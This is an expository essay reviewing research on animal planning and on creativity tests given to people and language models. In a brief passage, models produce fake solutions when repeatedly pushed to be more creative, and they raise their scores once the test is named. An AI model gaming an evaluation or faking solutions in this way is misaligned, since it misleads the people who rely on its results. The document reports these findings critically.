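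This is good evidence of invention by the standard definition, because the tool worked and was apparently new to its maker. Some doubt remains about what the birds did before capture, since in 2002 nobody had yet reported wild crows bending tools. Half the birds also failed, and skill with tools does not lead a crow to invent every useful one. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review from December 2025, describes an example. Some wild crows cut stepped, barbed tools from pandanus leaves, but captive adults that were good with sticks and had never made this kind of tool did not make one when researchers gave them the leaves. Young crows may need to learn it from others, much as young children need to see a hook.

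### Apes that saved tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested foresight in bonobos and orangutans that had learned to get grapes from an apparatus by inserting a plastic pipe. At the start of each trial, the ape could see the apparatus but not use it, and had access to the pipe and three useless objects. After five minutes the ape went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed whatever it had left behind. When it returned an hour later, the apparatus was unlocked, but the ape could get the grapes only if it had taken the pipe to the waiting room and brought it back.

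Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that three bonobos and three orangutans each had 16 trials and succeeded in seven on average. The worst ape succeeded twice and the best 15 times. An ape that always carried an object out and back but picked it at random would succeed about four times. Some apes also managed an overnight delay of 14 hours. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, a bonobo called Kuno did so in eight of 12 attempts.

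Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist who studies apes, was not persuaded. The apes had learned to use the pipe and had no experience with the other objects, so they might have picked it without thinking about the next hour. Most did not bring it back consistently until halfway through the experiment, which is what he would expect if they were gradually associating the pipe with grapes.

Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule this out with a control. Apes that had not taken part in the main tests received food for bringing the right tool back, but had no apparatus to use it on. If an association between carrying the tool and getting food were enough, these apes should have learned to carry it. Two of them never brought it back, and the others seldom did. But the control is weaker than it sounds, because the connection between carrying a tool for an hour and getting food is much less obvious to an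 animal that doesn't use the tool to get the food.

William Roberts and Miranda Feeney raised another possibility, that an ape might value a tool just because it is useful, without foreseeing when it would use it. Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, therefore gave 25 apes wooden boards in place of finished tools. An ape had eight minutes to split the boards into sticks before it got brief access to an apparatus with eight tubes. Each stick could be used only once, to release one grape. In one condition all eight tubes held grapes, in another only one did, and in a third the grapes lay on a table, where the apes didn't need sticks.

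The apes prepared sticks mainly when they needed them, which is hard to explain if they just liked having tools. But on average they made fewer than two in advance when eight would have been useful, and they did not prepare more when the period of access was shorter. The apparatus also stayed there while they worked, so seeing the grapes in it could have prompted them to start. Bräuer and Call show that apes fit their tool-making to the task, but preparing tools for a task they could not see would be stronger evidence of foresight.

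### Jays that stored breakfast

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis says that only humans can prepare for a need they don't currently feel. Western scrub-jays are good candidates for a counterexample because they hide food and come back for it later. In a 2007 experiment by Caroline Raby and colleagues, which Bräuer and Call summarise, jays spent two hours each morning shut in one of two compartments, alternating between them. One compartment always had food in the morning and the other never did. When the jays got the chance to store food in the evening, they put most of it in the compartment where they had gone hungry.

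The jays might have done this because they associated that compartment with hunger. To rule this out, a second test provided breakfast in both compartments, but always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reports that the jays buried peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment. Since they had not gone hungry in either compartment, the jays seem to have taken account of which food each would lack.

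Critics reply that jays are specialists at storing food. They may have evolved a tendency to spread each kind of food around, which would produce the same pattern without any planning for the next morning's meal. Such an inherited rule could be flexible and still work only for food. To answer the critics, researchers needed to show that a bird could plan for a task its ancestors never faced.

### Ravens that chose tools and tokens

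Wild ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter. Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), tested five hand-raised ravens on both, using four birds for each task. For the tool task, the ravens had five trials to learn that a particular stone would release food from an apparatus, and they also had a chance to learn that some other objects would not. The next day they saw the apparatus with food in it but had no stone. The experimenters then removed the apparatus and, an hour later in a different place, offered each bird a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the apparatus back 15 minutes after the bird chose.

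On average, the ravens chose the stone and used it successfully in 11 of 14 trials. One female found a way to open the apparatus without the stone in her ninth trial, so the experimenters excluded her from the later tool tests. In a similar bartering task, the ravens could exchange a token with a person for food. They had practised this exchange 35 times. They took 143 of a possible 144 tokens and exchanged about 78% of those they took.

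After a 17-hour wait, the ravens still succeeded in 89% of tool trials and 96% of bartering trials. Kabadayi and Osvath also put a small piece of food on the tray. The ravens always took it when there was no stone or token. When the stone or token would bring a better reward after 15 minutes, they chose it over the food in nearly three-quarters of trials. When the better reward was available almost at once, they chose the stone or token every time.

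Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise the first trials, when the birds had not yet had a chance to learn from the test. Across the two tasks, the ravens chose the right object in all eight first trials and then used it in six. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the behaviour was not a habit built up during the experiment, and that ravens, like apes, can plan in more than one domain.

### How much associative learning can explain

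The objection from associative learning seems stronger when it includes more than animals repeating actions that have just led to food. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, used a richer model in which objects and places that lead to food become valuable themselves. This effect, called conditioned reinforcement, explains why a rabbit that has often heard a click before getting food will learn to do things that produce only the click.

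The model keeps two running estimates. One, v, is the value of performing behaviour B on meeting stimulus S, and the other, w, is the value of the stimulus itself. When the behaviour leads to a new stimulus S′, both estimates move towards the worth of S′:

Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is inborn value, which food has and a stone doesn't, and α is the speed of learning. Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of the good food to 6. When a simulated raven first uses the stone on the apparatus and gets food, the value of the apparatus rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The second success raises it to 2.16, and further successes bring it closer to 6. As the apparatus becomes valuable, so does picking up the stone, because the stone leads to the apparatus.

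The simulated raven chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of that behaviour. If taking the stone has reached a value of 5 and taking the small piece of food is worth 2, the raven will choose the stone about 95% of the time. It has no representation of what will happen in 15 minutes, even though its choice looks like self-control.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the training and tests from both the ape and the raven study. They did better than chance, and the simulated ravens outperformed the simulated apes, as the real ones had. In the model, this difference came from the ravens' longer training and their chance to learn that the other objects were useless. The model also reproduced the ravens' near-perfect scores when they didn't have to wait for the better reward and their lower scores when they did. A simpler version without w failed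 because it came to prefer the small piece of food.

Real ravens did better on the tool task than Lind's simulated ones, perhaps because the real birds had grown up handling many objects. The largest mismatch was in the control that Mulcahy and Call had designed to exclude association, where real apes brought the tool back less often than the model predicted. Lind could reduce that gap by penalising the behaviour more heavily in the model, but the model is less convincing if it needs an adjustment for the test its critics care about. He concludes only that these studies cannot rule out associative learning. He leaves out the jays because his model does not cover inherited specialisations for storing food.

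The simulation does weaken the argument from first trials. Before a raven first saw the tray, it had already earned food with the stone or token and learned that the other objects were worthless, so it was making a new choice but already knew which object was valuable. The birds did hide the objects for the first time during these trials, but ravens habitually hide food, so hiding a valuable object may not have required a plan.

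Osvath and Kabadayi replied to other critics in 2018 by defining flexible planning as making decisions about a future beyond what the senses can currently detect, in a domain for which the animal has no predisposition. Lind answers that his model meets this definition. If so, meeting it is not enough to show foresight, which requires the animal to represent the future need. An associative explanation would not make the ravens' behaviour trivial, since, as Lind notes, related learning methods have produced programs that beat people at chess and Go.

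Association also doesn't explain everything that birds do. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, describes chicks that can get round a barrier by first moving away from what they want. The chicks have no earlier experience of the problem, so they can't have learned this from rewards. But since the ability appears to be inherited, it isn't evidence of invention either.

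### The case that human foresight differs in kind

In *The evolution of foresight*, Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) argue that people have a general faculty of mental time travel, which lets them relive particular past events and imagine particular events that have not happened. They think that memory evolved because it aids future survival, and that some kinds of memory let an animal prepare more flexibly than others. A learned association can prepare it for something that regularly follows a cue. Memory for particular events is more flexible because a person can recombine its contents into a situation that has never occurred, such as a wedding where two feuding relatives have to sit at the same table. The same ability would let someone invent a story, so it is relevant to creativity as well as planning.

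On this view, an animal that prepares for one kind of event, even overnight, as when a raven keeps a stone for a familiar apparatus, has shown much less than a person who can plan for almost anything. In a commentary on the ape experiment, Suddendorf nevertheless called the apes' behaviour the most extensive foresight yet seen in non-human primates. He has still kept to the broader thesis. Undark's *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022), a review of his book with Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley, reports their argument that imagining the future while recalling the past was a key development in human evolution. It adds that babies cannot do this, so the claim is about an ability humans normally develop with age.

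Some early evidence that apes cannot plan has not held up. Suddendorf and Corballis saw a sign of poor foresight in a study where chimpanzees failed to save tokens for a later exchange. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that both chimpanzees and orangutans succeeded when the task was repeated. But the paper also gives another possible explanation: the apes might have chosen the token because training had made it attractive, and then separately remembered what to do with it. Their success therefore does not show that they planned.

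An observation from a zoo is harder to explain as the product of training. Bräuer and Call recount a report by Osvath and Elin Karvonen about a male chimpanzee that threw stones at visitors. Before visitors arrived, he broke pieces of cement off parts of his enclosure, piled them up and covered them with hay. No experimenter had rewarded him for this, and he both made and stored the pieces for later use. But this was one animal outside a controlled experiment, and he could have learned from earlier encounters with visitors that a hidden supply was useful.

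Human planning has a far greater range than animal planning. Whether the two also differ in kind depends on whether any other animal represents future events at all, and success with a familiar tool cannot show that. If some animals do, human foresight could still be far more powerful because we can combine more ideas and use language to plan together.

### What a convincing experiment would need

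Several controls would make a claim of insight or planning more credible. The animal should succeed on its first trial, before it can learn the answer from the test, and the experimenter should know what it learned in earlier training. New materials help, but Betty's wire shows that an animal can use an old movement on a new material. A complete record of the animal's life would be better still, which favours hand-raised birds over wild-caught ones. The task should also include a condition in which the supposed solution is useless, to see whether the animal stops using it.

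Experimenters also have to remove cues that could prompt the right choice. Kabadayi and Osvath did this fairly well by offering the tray away from the apparatus and, in the bartering task, having it presented by someone who had never bartered with the birds. Lind recommends giving no rewards during the test, so that the animal cannot learn from them. Claims about planning inside neural networks and learning in biobots need similar precautions.

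The hardest control is to make all the options equally valuable in the animal's past. The ravens' stone had earned food, while the other objects on the tray had not. The jays' second test handled this better, because both foods were familiar and the right choice depended on where each would be missing. But the jays were doing something they had evolved to do. A better experiment would combine the strengths of both by offering equally valuable options in a task the animal did not evolve to do.

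For example, an experimenter could teach hand-raised ravens to use a stone on an apparatus and to exchange a token with a person, with equal practice and rewards for both. One evening, each bird would learn for the first time which of the two opportunities would be available the next morning. After the experimenter had removed every sign of that opportunity, the bird would choose either the stone or the token. A raven that relied only on the learned value of the objects would have no reason to prefer one. If most of a large group chose the object they would need in the morning on that first evening, the associative explanation would have to be revised to account for the result.

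## Psychological creativity tests given to people and language models

Psychologists have long measured creativity with short written tests. Language models can take many of these tests in the same form as people, so the results help in judging the claim that machines are creative, but less so than people. Most of the tests measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to one prompt. Divergent thinking is one component of creativity, and someone can be good at it without ever finishing anything worthwhile.

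### Naming ten unrelated words

In the Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021, people name ten words that differ from one another as much as possible in all their meanings and uses. The words must be single English nouns, excluding proper names and technical terms. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024), Hubert, Awa and Zabelina gave the test to GPT-4 and a group of people, who took about two minutes on average.

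A computer does the scoring. It uses GloVe, a system that turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, according to which other words appear near it in a huge collection of text. Words that keep similar company get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a semantic distance. The score is the mean distance over all pairs of words, multiplied by 100:

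score = 100 × mean of [1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)]

Suppose someone writes only "cat", "dog" and "treaty", and the cosine is 0.8 for cat and dog and 0.1 for each of the other two pairs (all figures here are invented). The distances are then 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.67, so the score is 67. If the person replaces "dog" with "gravel" and the cosines become 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and the score is 90. The score rises this much because one pair of related words lowers the average a lot in a short list.

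In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure and scored only the first seven valid words, so that a response with a spelling mistake or two could still be scored. Seven words make 21 pairs. Scores typically fall between 50 and 100. They also explain that psychologists take this small task seriously because people who score well on it tend to do well on other creativity tests and on insight problems.

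### Finding new uses for a brick

In the Alternative Uses Task, people have a few minutes to list as many uses as possible for an everyday object, such as a brick. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the task's four scores. Fluency is the number of ideas, flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, elaboration is the amount of detail, and originality is how new and uncommon the ideas are. Someone who suggests using bricks to build a house, a wall and a garage has three ideas in one category, and none of them is original.

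Originality is the hardest to score. Traditionally, two or more expert judges rate every idea, which is slow and depends on their taste. Software can now rate ideas, either by measuring the semantic distance between the object and its proposed use or with a language model trained to imitate human raters. Scores from one such model, OCSAI, correlate with human ratings at 0.81, so they account for about two-thirds of the variation in those ratings (0.81² ≈ 0.66). Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues warn that an automated measure that agrees with human ratings of people's writing still needs a separate check on machine writing, which may have different stylistic patterns.

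The early comparisons that Domanti and colleagues list had mixed results. In one, 42 psychology students produced more original and surprising ideas than GPT-3, but GPT-3's ideas were more useful. In another, 100 people and six chatbots scored about the same, with about 9% of the people scoring higher than the chatbots. In a third, three chatbots outscored 256 people on average, but the best people matched or outscored the chatbots. The models improved between these studies, and the scoring methods differed.

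Domanti and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4o and 81 psychology students. GPT-4o was more original than the less creative students and less original than the more creative ones. Its scores clustered around the students' average, and none were as low as the students' worst or as high as their best.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons of divergent thinking, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model at the low end of that range beats about 69% of people, and one at the high end beats more than 99%. This wide range suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. Huang and colleagues note that part of the advantage comes from fluency, the number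 of ideas produced, which is a poor basis for comparing people with software because software doesn't get tired.

### Whether models beat the average person

The two largest comparisons both used the Divergent Association Task but seem to disagree. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people and found that several models beat the human average. Dawei Wang and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) compared 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses. They found people slightly ahead on average, according to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026). *Beating the Bot* (HKU Bulletin, 2026), in which two of Wang's team describe the work, puts both averages at about 79, so the gap must be small.

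Part of the explanation is that "the average person" differs from one study to another. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues drew their sample from visitors to the test's website, all from English-speaking countries, and balanced it by age and sex. Wang's team tested people in Asia, North America, Europe and Australia. The human average was 76.95 in the 2024 study by Hubert and colleagues, and 80.86 in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions. A model that averaged 79 would score above the first average and below the second, although small differences in scoring may account for some of the gap between them.

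The studies also grouped models differently. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues gave each model its own average from 500 answers, each in a new conversation. In their main comparison, only GPT-4 beat people. Google's GeminiPro was level with them, and the others, including Claude 3 and GPT-4-turbo, scored lower. Wang's average of 79 pools AI platforms, so high scores from some models can offset low scores from others. Some models could well beat the average person even if models as a group do not.

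Scores also depend on a model's settings and instructions. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, which flattens its word probabilities, its average score rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. Telling GPT-4 to vary the etymology of its words also raised its scores, while telling it to rely on opposites lowered them, since opposites such as light and darkness are close in meaning. An abstract of an earlier version of Wang's study, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that scores fell when the researchers told models to answer as Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs.

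With samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Human scores have a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the average of 9,198 people has a standard error of 6.6 / √9198, or about 0.07. A gap of 0.2 points would be about three times the standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but nobody could notice it in a list of words. The safest reading of both studies is that typical models of their period scored about as well as typical people.

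Both also conclude that the best people are ahead of the models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found no model whose average reached that of the top half of human scores. On a bell curve, the mean of the top half lies near the 79th percentile, so a model can outscore three-quarters of people and still fall below it. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because it selects the highest-scoring people, some of whom will have been lucky, but averages all of a model's answers.

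Wang's data partly answer this objection. According to HKU Bulletin, human scores ranged from about 35 to 95 and AI scores from about 70 to 85, so the highest human scores were well above the models'. But 85 is not a fixed limit for machines, because GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at a high temperature. In University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, Olson stressed that many people can outperform the models on his test.

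### Scores for newer models

The models tested in these studies are no longer new. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the newest model in Bellemare-Pepin's wider comparison came out in June 2025. Zhuo and colleagues cite Wang's paper as a 2025 publication, so the models it tested also predate 2026.

Zhuo and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.6 and DeepSeek V4. Each answered 700 times. The smallest had 14 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the largest had 2.4 trillion. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a model's score from its size and its family:

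score = 72.85 + 1.52 × log₁₀(billions of parameters) + family constant

Some of the models' averages can be calculated from the equation. Kimi 2.6 has 1,000 billion parameters, and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The Kimi constant is 6.05, so the prediction is 72.85 + 4.56 + 6.05, or about 83.5. This matches Kimi 2.6's actual average because it was the only member of its family in the study. The same method gives a joint average of about 78.8 for the two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and about 75.4 for the two versions of DeepSeek V4. The human average was 80.9.

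At least one model from 2026 beat the average person, by about 0.4 standard deviations, while other capable models did not. These scores show no sign of the steep progress that models have made in mathematics or programming. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had already found that GPT-4-turbo scored lower than the older GPT-4.

Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. The curved version of their equation peaks at about 96 billion parameters and then falls. This is weak evidence that very large models do worse, because a curve of that kind has to turn down somewhere and the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates. The curve does suggest that developers cannot count on size alone to raise these scores. They might raise them by training a model for the task, but a higher score would then reflect the training more than creativity in general.

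### Collective diversity

A model can score well on every list while writing much the same list each time. In Bellemare-Pepin's study, "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in 60%. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. People's most common word, "car", appeared in only 1.4% of theirs. If lists are independent, two from GPT-4 will both contain "microscope" about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), while two people will both write "car" about once in 5,000 pairs.

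Collective diversity is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another. The usual test score compares words only within each list, so it doesn't measure this. Wang's team counted the different words in random samples of 1,000 words from the human answers and 1,000 from the models' answers. HKU Bulletin reports an average of 577 different words for people and 181 for models.

To compare answers longer than one word, researchers use a language model to turn each answer into a vector, as GloVe does for single words, and then measure the distances between different respondents' answers. Formatting can distort the result, since two numbered lists may get similar vectors even if their items differ. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) deals with this by asking for short phrases and putting every suggested use of a rope into the same sentence template before comparing them.

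A pool might still be diverse if it came from many models. Patel and colleagues tested this with 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed uses for ten objects and answered 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. The researchers divided the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, compared only models from different developers. They measured distance as before, as 1 minus the cosine.

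On the Alternative Uses Task, the mean distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest, an average drop of 0.0139 per group, or 0.11 over the eight steps. On the everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some developers have more models than others, so Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per developer in each group, and the trend was downward every time.

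Shared training data, or developers training their models on the output of other models, could explain the fall, but we cannot tell from the study which is responsible. A change in the form of the answers could also explain it. Patel and colleagues turned each list of uses into a single vector, so if newer models write longer lists in a similar style, the distance may shrink even when the ideas are as varied as before. They say that further checks should control for length and structure.

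The study also concludes that models are becoming less creative, which goes beyond what it measured. If every model moved from dull ideas to the same brilliant one, each would be more original, but the pool of ideas would be less diverse. The study did not score originality, and it had no human group to show how much people's lists would differ by the same measure.

### Simulated writers and real partners

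Dong and Yakura (2026) compared machines with people in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI system, and others thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. The researchers measured each metaphor's similarity to the average of all the others on the same topic. Lower similarity means a more varied pool.

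Without AI, the native speakers' metaphors had a mean similarity of 0.421 and the non-native speakers' 0.398. When AI supplied the ideas, the figures rose to 0.457 and 0.451, so both groups' metaphors became less varied and the gap between the groups shrank. When people thought of the metaphors themselves and AI helped explain them, the figures stayed close to the original level, at 0.426 and 0.409, although the explanations became more alike.

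Dong and Yakura then tried replacing the writers with language models. They gave three models descriptions of the real participants, including age, sex, education and first language, and asked each model to write as those people. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including those where AI had supplied the ideas. The most varied simulated pool, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75.3% as diverse as the pool from people who worked alone.

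Having the simulated non-native speakers think in their own languages and then translate narrowed the gap but did not close it. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, is the obvious response to complaints about sameness, but similarity levelled off at around 0.50 as the temperature rose. Only GPT-4o mini fell below that level, at the highest temperature, where about one word in seven was gibberish.

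The simulation was fairly crude, because a person's age and first language are a poor guide to the experiences, such as an odd job or a childhood holiday, that might suggest a metaphor. A model given someone's diaries might do better than one given only demographic details. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the simulations were not in the researchers' preregistered plan. It gives good evidence that brief descriptions and a higher temperature do not reproduce human variety, but weaker evidence that no method could.

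McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed Clin Lai and Roger Beaty, two of the researchers on a Penn State study in which people took turns with an AI chatbot. The study compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of one person and a chatbot, on the Alternative Uses Task and on storytelling. Human pairs came up with about 10 uses per object and mixed pairs with about 12. The chatbot's ideas at first seemed more original than people's, but they were also longer, at about 13 words compared with about three. The difference in originality disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

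The human pairs' ideas also differed more from one another. Some of that is almost inevitable, because each person in the human pairs had a different partner, while everyone in the other group worked with a chatbot. But people's own contributions were also more varied when their partner was human, so the chatbot seems to have affected what its partners thought of. Lai suggests that people working with the chatbot may have been less engaged. The study had no group working alone, so it cannot show whether the chatbot narrowed people's ideas or a human partner widened them.

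Homogeneity matters more to some claims about creativity than to others. Someone predicting cultural decline might worry a great deal if a million people receive the same clever idea. It matters much less to someone asking whether a model can have a new idea at all, since the idea could be original the first time. But repetition does undermine historical novelty. If a model suggests the same use for a brick to everyone who asks, at most one of them gets an idea that nobody has had before.

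### Whether the test measures the same thing in a model

Naming unrelated words is not valuable in itself, but psychologists use it as a creativity test because performance on it correlates with other abilities in people. Researchers have to show separately that it correlates with anything in a language model. Similarly, a coach might use a sprint to estimate how well a person jumps, because people who run fast also tend to jump well, but no one would use a car's speed to estimate how well it jumps.

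Domanti and colleagues asked the students and GPT-4o for lists of related words and used the answers to map how each group's concepts were connected. In people, a flexible network, with short routes between distant ideas, tends to go with originality. The comparison between GPT-4o and the more creative students fitted this pattern, but GPT-4o produced more original ideas than the less creative students despite having a more rigid network. It apparently reached its ideas in a way that the usual account of human originality does not describe.

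Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. All their models scored higher when given the test's instructions than when simply asked to list ten words, so the models were responding to the task. GPT-4, the best model on the word task, also beat GPT-3.5 at writing haikus, film synopses and very short stories, according to a program that measures how far apart the ideas in a text are. But human haikus and synopses scored higher than GPT-4's, although GPT-4 had beaten people at naming words. The human writers were probably more skilled than the average test-taker, so the two comparisons are not equivalent. Still, beating people at the word test does not guarantee beating them at writing, even by a similar automated measure.

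Another difficulty is that a model may have been trained on papers about the word task, including the scoring method and examples of good answers, while a person usually has not seen the task before. The animals' training histories raised the same problem, but developers seldom publish a full record of a model's training data. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues say they cannot rule out earlier exposure and suggest that researchers keep new tasks secret until testing.

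Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, tested for the effect directly. They replaced the usual instructions with a prompt that named the Divergent Association Task and asked for ten words that would maximise the model's score on it. Most model families scored higher. The models had evidently learned something about the test, or could infer from its name what it rewarded. This does not necessarily mean they had memorised their usual answers, but it makes it harder to treat a high score as spontaneous imagination.

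### Distance without aptness

The word task measures distance but not effectiveness, the other half of the standard definition. To show how much this matters, Nakajima and colleagues had a computer draw nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. They scored these lists and the models' lists with SBERT, a newer system than GloVe whose scores are less distorted by rare words. No family of models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature.

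Drawing words at random involves no ideas, so a test on which random draws score highest cannot by itself identify creativity. The test may still be useful for people, who can't easily choose words at random. They have to search memory for something far from "cat" and "treaty", so distance may be a sign of how well that search works, whereas a computer can produce distant words without searching this way. The abstract of the earlier version of Wang's study describes a related problem in which models started to produce fake solutions when the researchers kept telling them to be more creative.

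Nakajima and colleagues propose a conditional version of the test, in which test-takers get a cue word and name ten nouns that are related to it but differ from one another as much as possible. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash produced words including "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "aggregate". The researchers used 539 cues and scored each list for novelty and appropriateness. Novelty is the mean distance between the words, as before, and appropriateness is higher when the words are closer to the cue. Random nouns score high on novelty but low on appropriateness, so listing them is no longer the best strategy.

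On this test, smaller families of models often scored highest for creativity. More advanced models chose words that were more fitting but closer together in meaning. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to please users pushes them towards safe, relevant answers.

Some of that trade-off follows from geometry, however. If each word has a cosine of 0.5 with the cue and the words are otherwise unrelated, any two of them will have a cosine of about 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which gives a novelty of 75. If each word's cosine with the cue is only 0.2, the cosine between any two words is about 0.04 and the novelty is 96. A model whose words are closer to the cue therefore scores lower on novelty even if it draws on an equally wide range of apt words. The researchers allow for this by looking at the best novelty available at each level of aptness. But they also give slightly more weight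 to novelty once a list is apt enough, and the advanced models might have done better with a different weighting.

The conditional test is still an improvement, because it measures aptness instead of ignoring it or assuming, as Cropley's ceiling does, that the most likely word is the most apt. But it measures aptness only in a limited sense. "Fragmentation" is close to "unity" because the two words appear in similar texts, which does not show whether anyone would find the connection useful or interesting. The Alternative Uses Task can do better if human judges also rate whether a use would work, and asking experts about finished work would be better still.

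### One model standing for millions of users

Statistical comparisons usually treat each answer as coming from a separate individual, but 500 answers from GPT-4 all come from one network, which starts each conversation with no memory of the others. Collecting more answers gives a more precise average for GPT-4 but doesn't show how other models would perform. Wang's 215,542 responses therefore represent far fewer than 215,542 independent cases.

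The repetition is harder to interpret because a model starts each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones. A person who took the word task 500 times, forgetting each attempt, might also keep answering "car" and "dog". Experiments compare one model's repeated answers with single answers from thousands of people, so they show that a model is more repetitive than a population, but not that it is more repetitive than one person under the same conditions.

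The right comparison depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's ideas are as original as a person's should compare individual answers, which are close in originality on average. Finding out what happens when a company replaces 100 people in a brainstorming session with 100 copies of a model requires comparing each group's answers as a whole, and there the people have a clear lead. A fairer version of this second test would show the model its previous answers and tell it to avoid them, because people in a group hear one another's suggestions and can avoid repeating them. Dong and Yakura did not do this with their simulated writers, each of which answered as a separate person.

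## Stories, poems and research ideas judged by people

### Consensual assessment

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a more direct way to measure creativity. In her consensual assessment technique, people who know a field rate how creative finished work is. Each judge works alone, without being given a definition of creativity or told who made each piece. If the judges largely agree, researchers take the average rating as a measure of the work's creativity.

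Having people judge stories, poems and research ideas is closer to how people recognise creativity outside the laboratory, where editors choose poems and committees choose research proposals. It also covers both halves of the standard definition, because someone who has read a lot of poetry can tell whether an image is fresh and whether it works. A list of random nouns can score well on the word test but would be unlikely to impress a poetry editor.

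The technique depends on agreement between judges, which researchers can measure. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, had three trained evaluators rate 1,103 ideas from 1 to 7, including ideas for saving water. A single evaluator's ratings had a reliability of 0.45, which means that a little under half of the variation came from differences between the ideas. The rest came from the quirks of the evaluators. Averaging the ratings of k judges cancels some of these quirks, so reliability rises from r to:

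reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For three evaluators, this is 1.35 / 1.9, or 0.71. Ten would reach about 0.89.

High reliability shows that the judges share a standard, but they could all overlook the same things. The judges also rate only the work, so their ratings cannot show whether its maker meets the agency condition. Most comparisons of people with language models use only part of the procedure. Judges in these studies often rate how good a story is, or choose the better written of two passages, but a story can be good without being especially creative.

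### One poem by a person and one by GPT-5

In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, compares one of his own poems with one by GPT-5. In May 2025 he was watching a television series based on the novel *The Leopard*, in which a dying Sicilian prince speaks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for a few specks of happiness. Holyoak's house had burned down two months earlier, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of his town. He spent three and a half months on "The Sifter", an 18-line poem about searching through a failing memory. The day after he finished, he gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for an 18-line poem inspired by them, which it produced in seconds.

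Holyoak showed the two poems, without names, to a senior poet and editor and to a young prize-winning poet, and asked them to compare the two and say which one an AI had written. Both identified it correctly and preferred Holyoak's. GPT-5 had written rhyming couplets with lines such as "In every loss, a lesson made". The younger poet found its poem bland, and the older one called it a closed system of platitudes. Holyoak's poem alternates formal stanzas with short unrhymed fragments, one of them about meeting his newborn son's gaze.

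GPT-5 is a capable model, but given a bare request it wrote a poem that two experts thought much weaker than Holyoak's. One case cannot show how often that would happen, and two people guessing at random would both identify the right poem one time in four. Holyoak also chose a prompt that had already moved him and had months to reject his own bad ideas, while GPT-5 had one attempt. He says that human poems are not always better, and his senior judge remarked that a person could have written GPT-5's.

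The case is more useful as a record of where a poem came from. Much of it supports his view that creativity draws on lived experience, since the fragments come from his son's birth and from sea grass he watched in Sweden. But the image of "last year's first snowflake" began when he found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and it never snows where he lives. He got that image by searching through words and recognising one that fitted, which a system without lived experience might also do.

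### Short stories by ChatGPT

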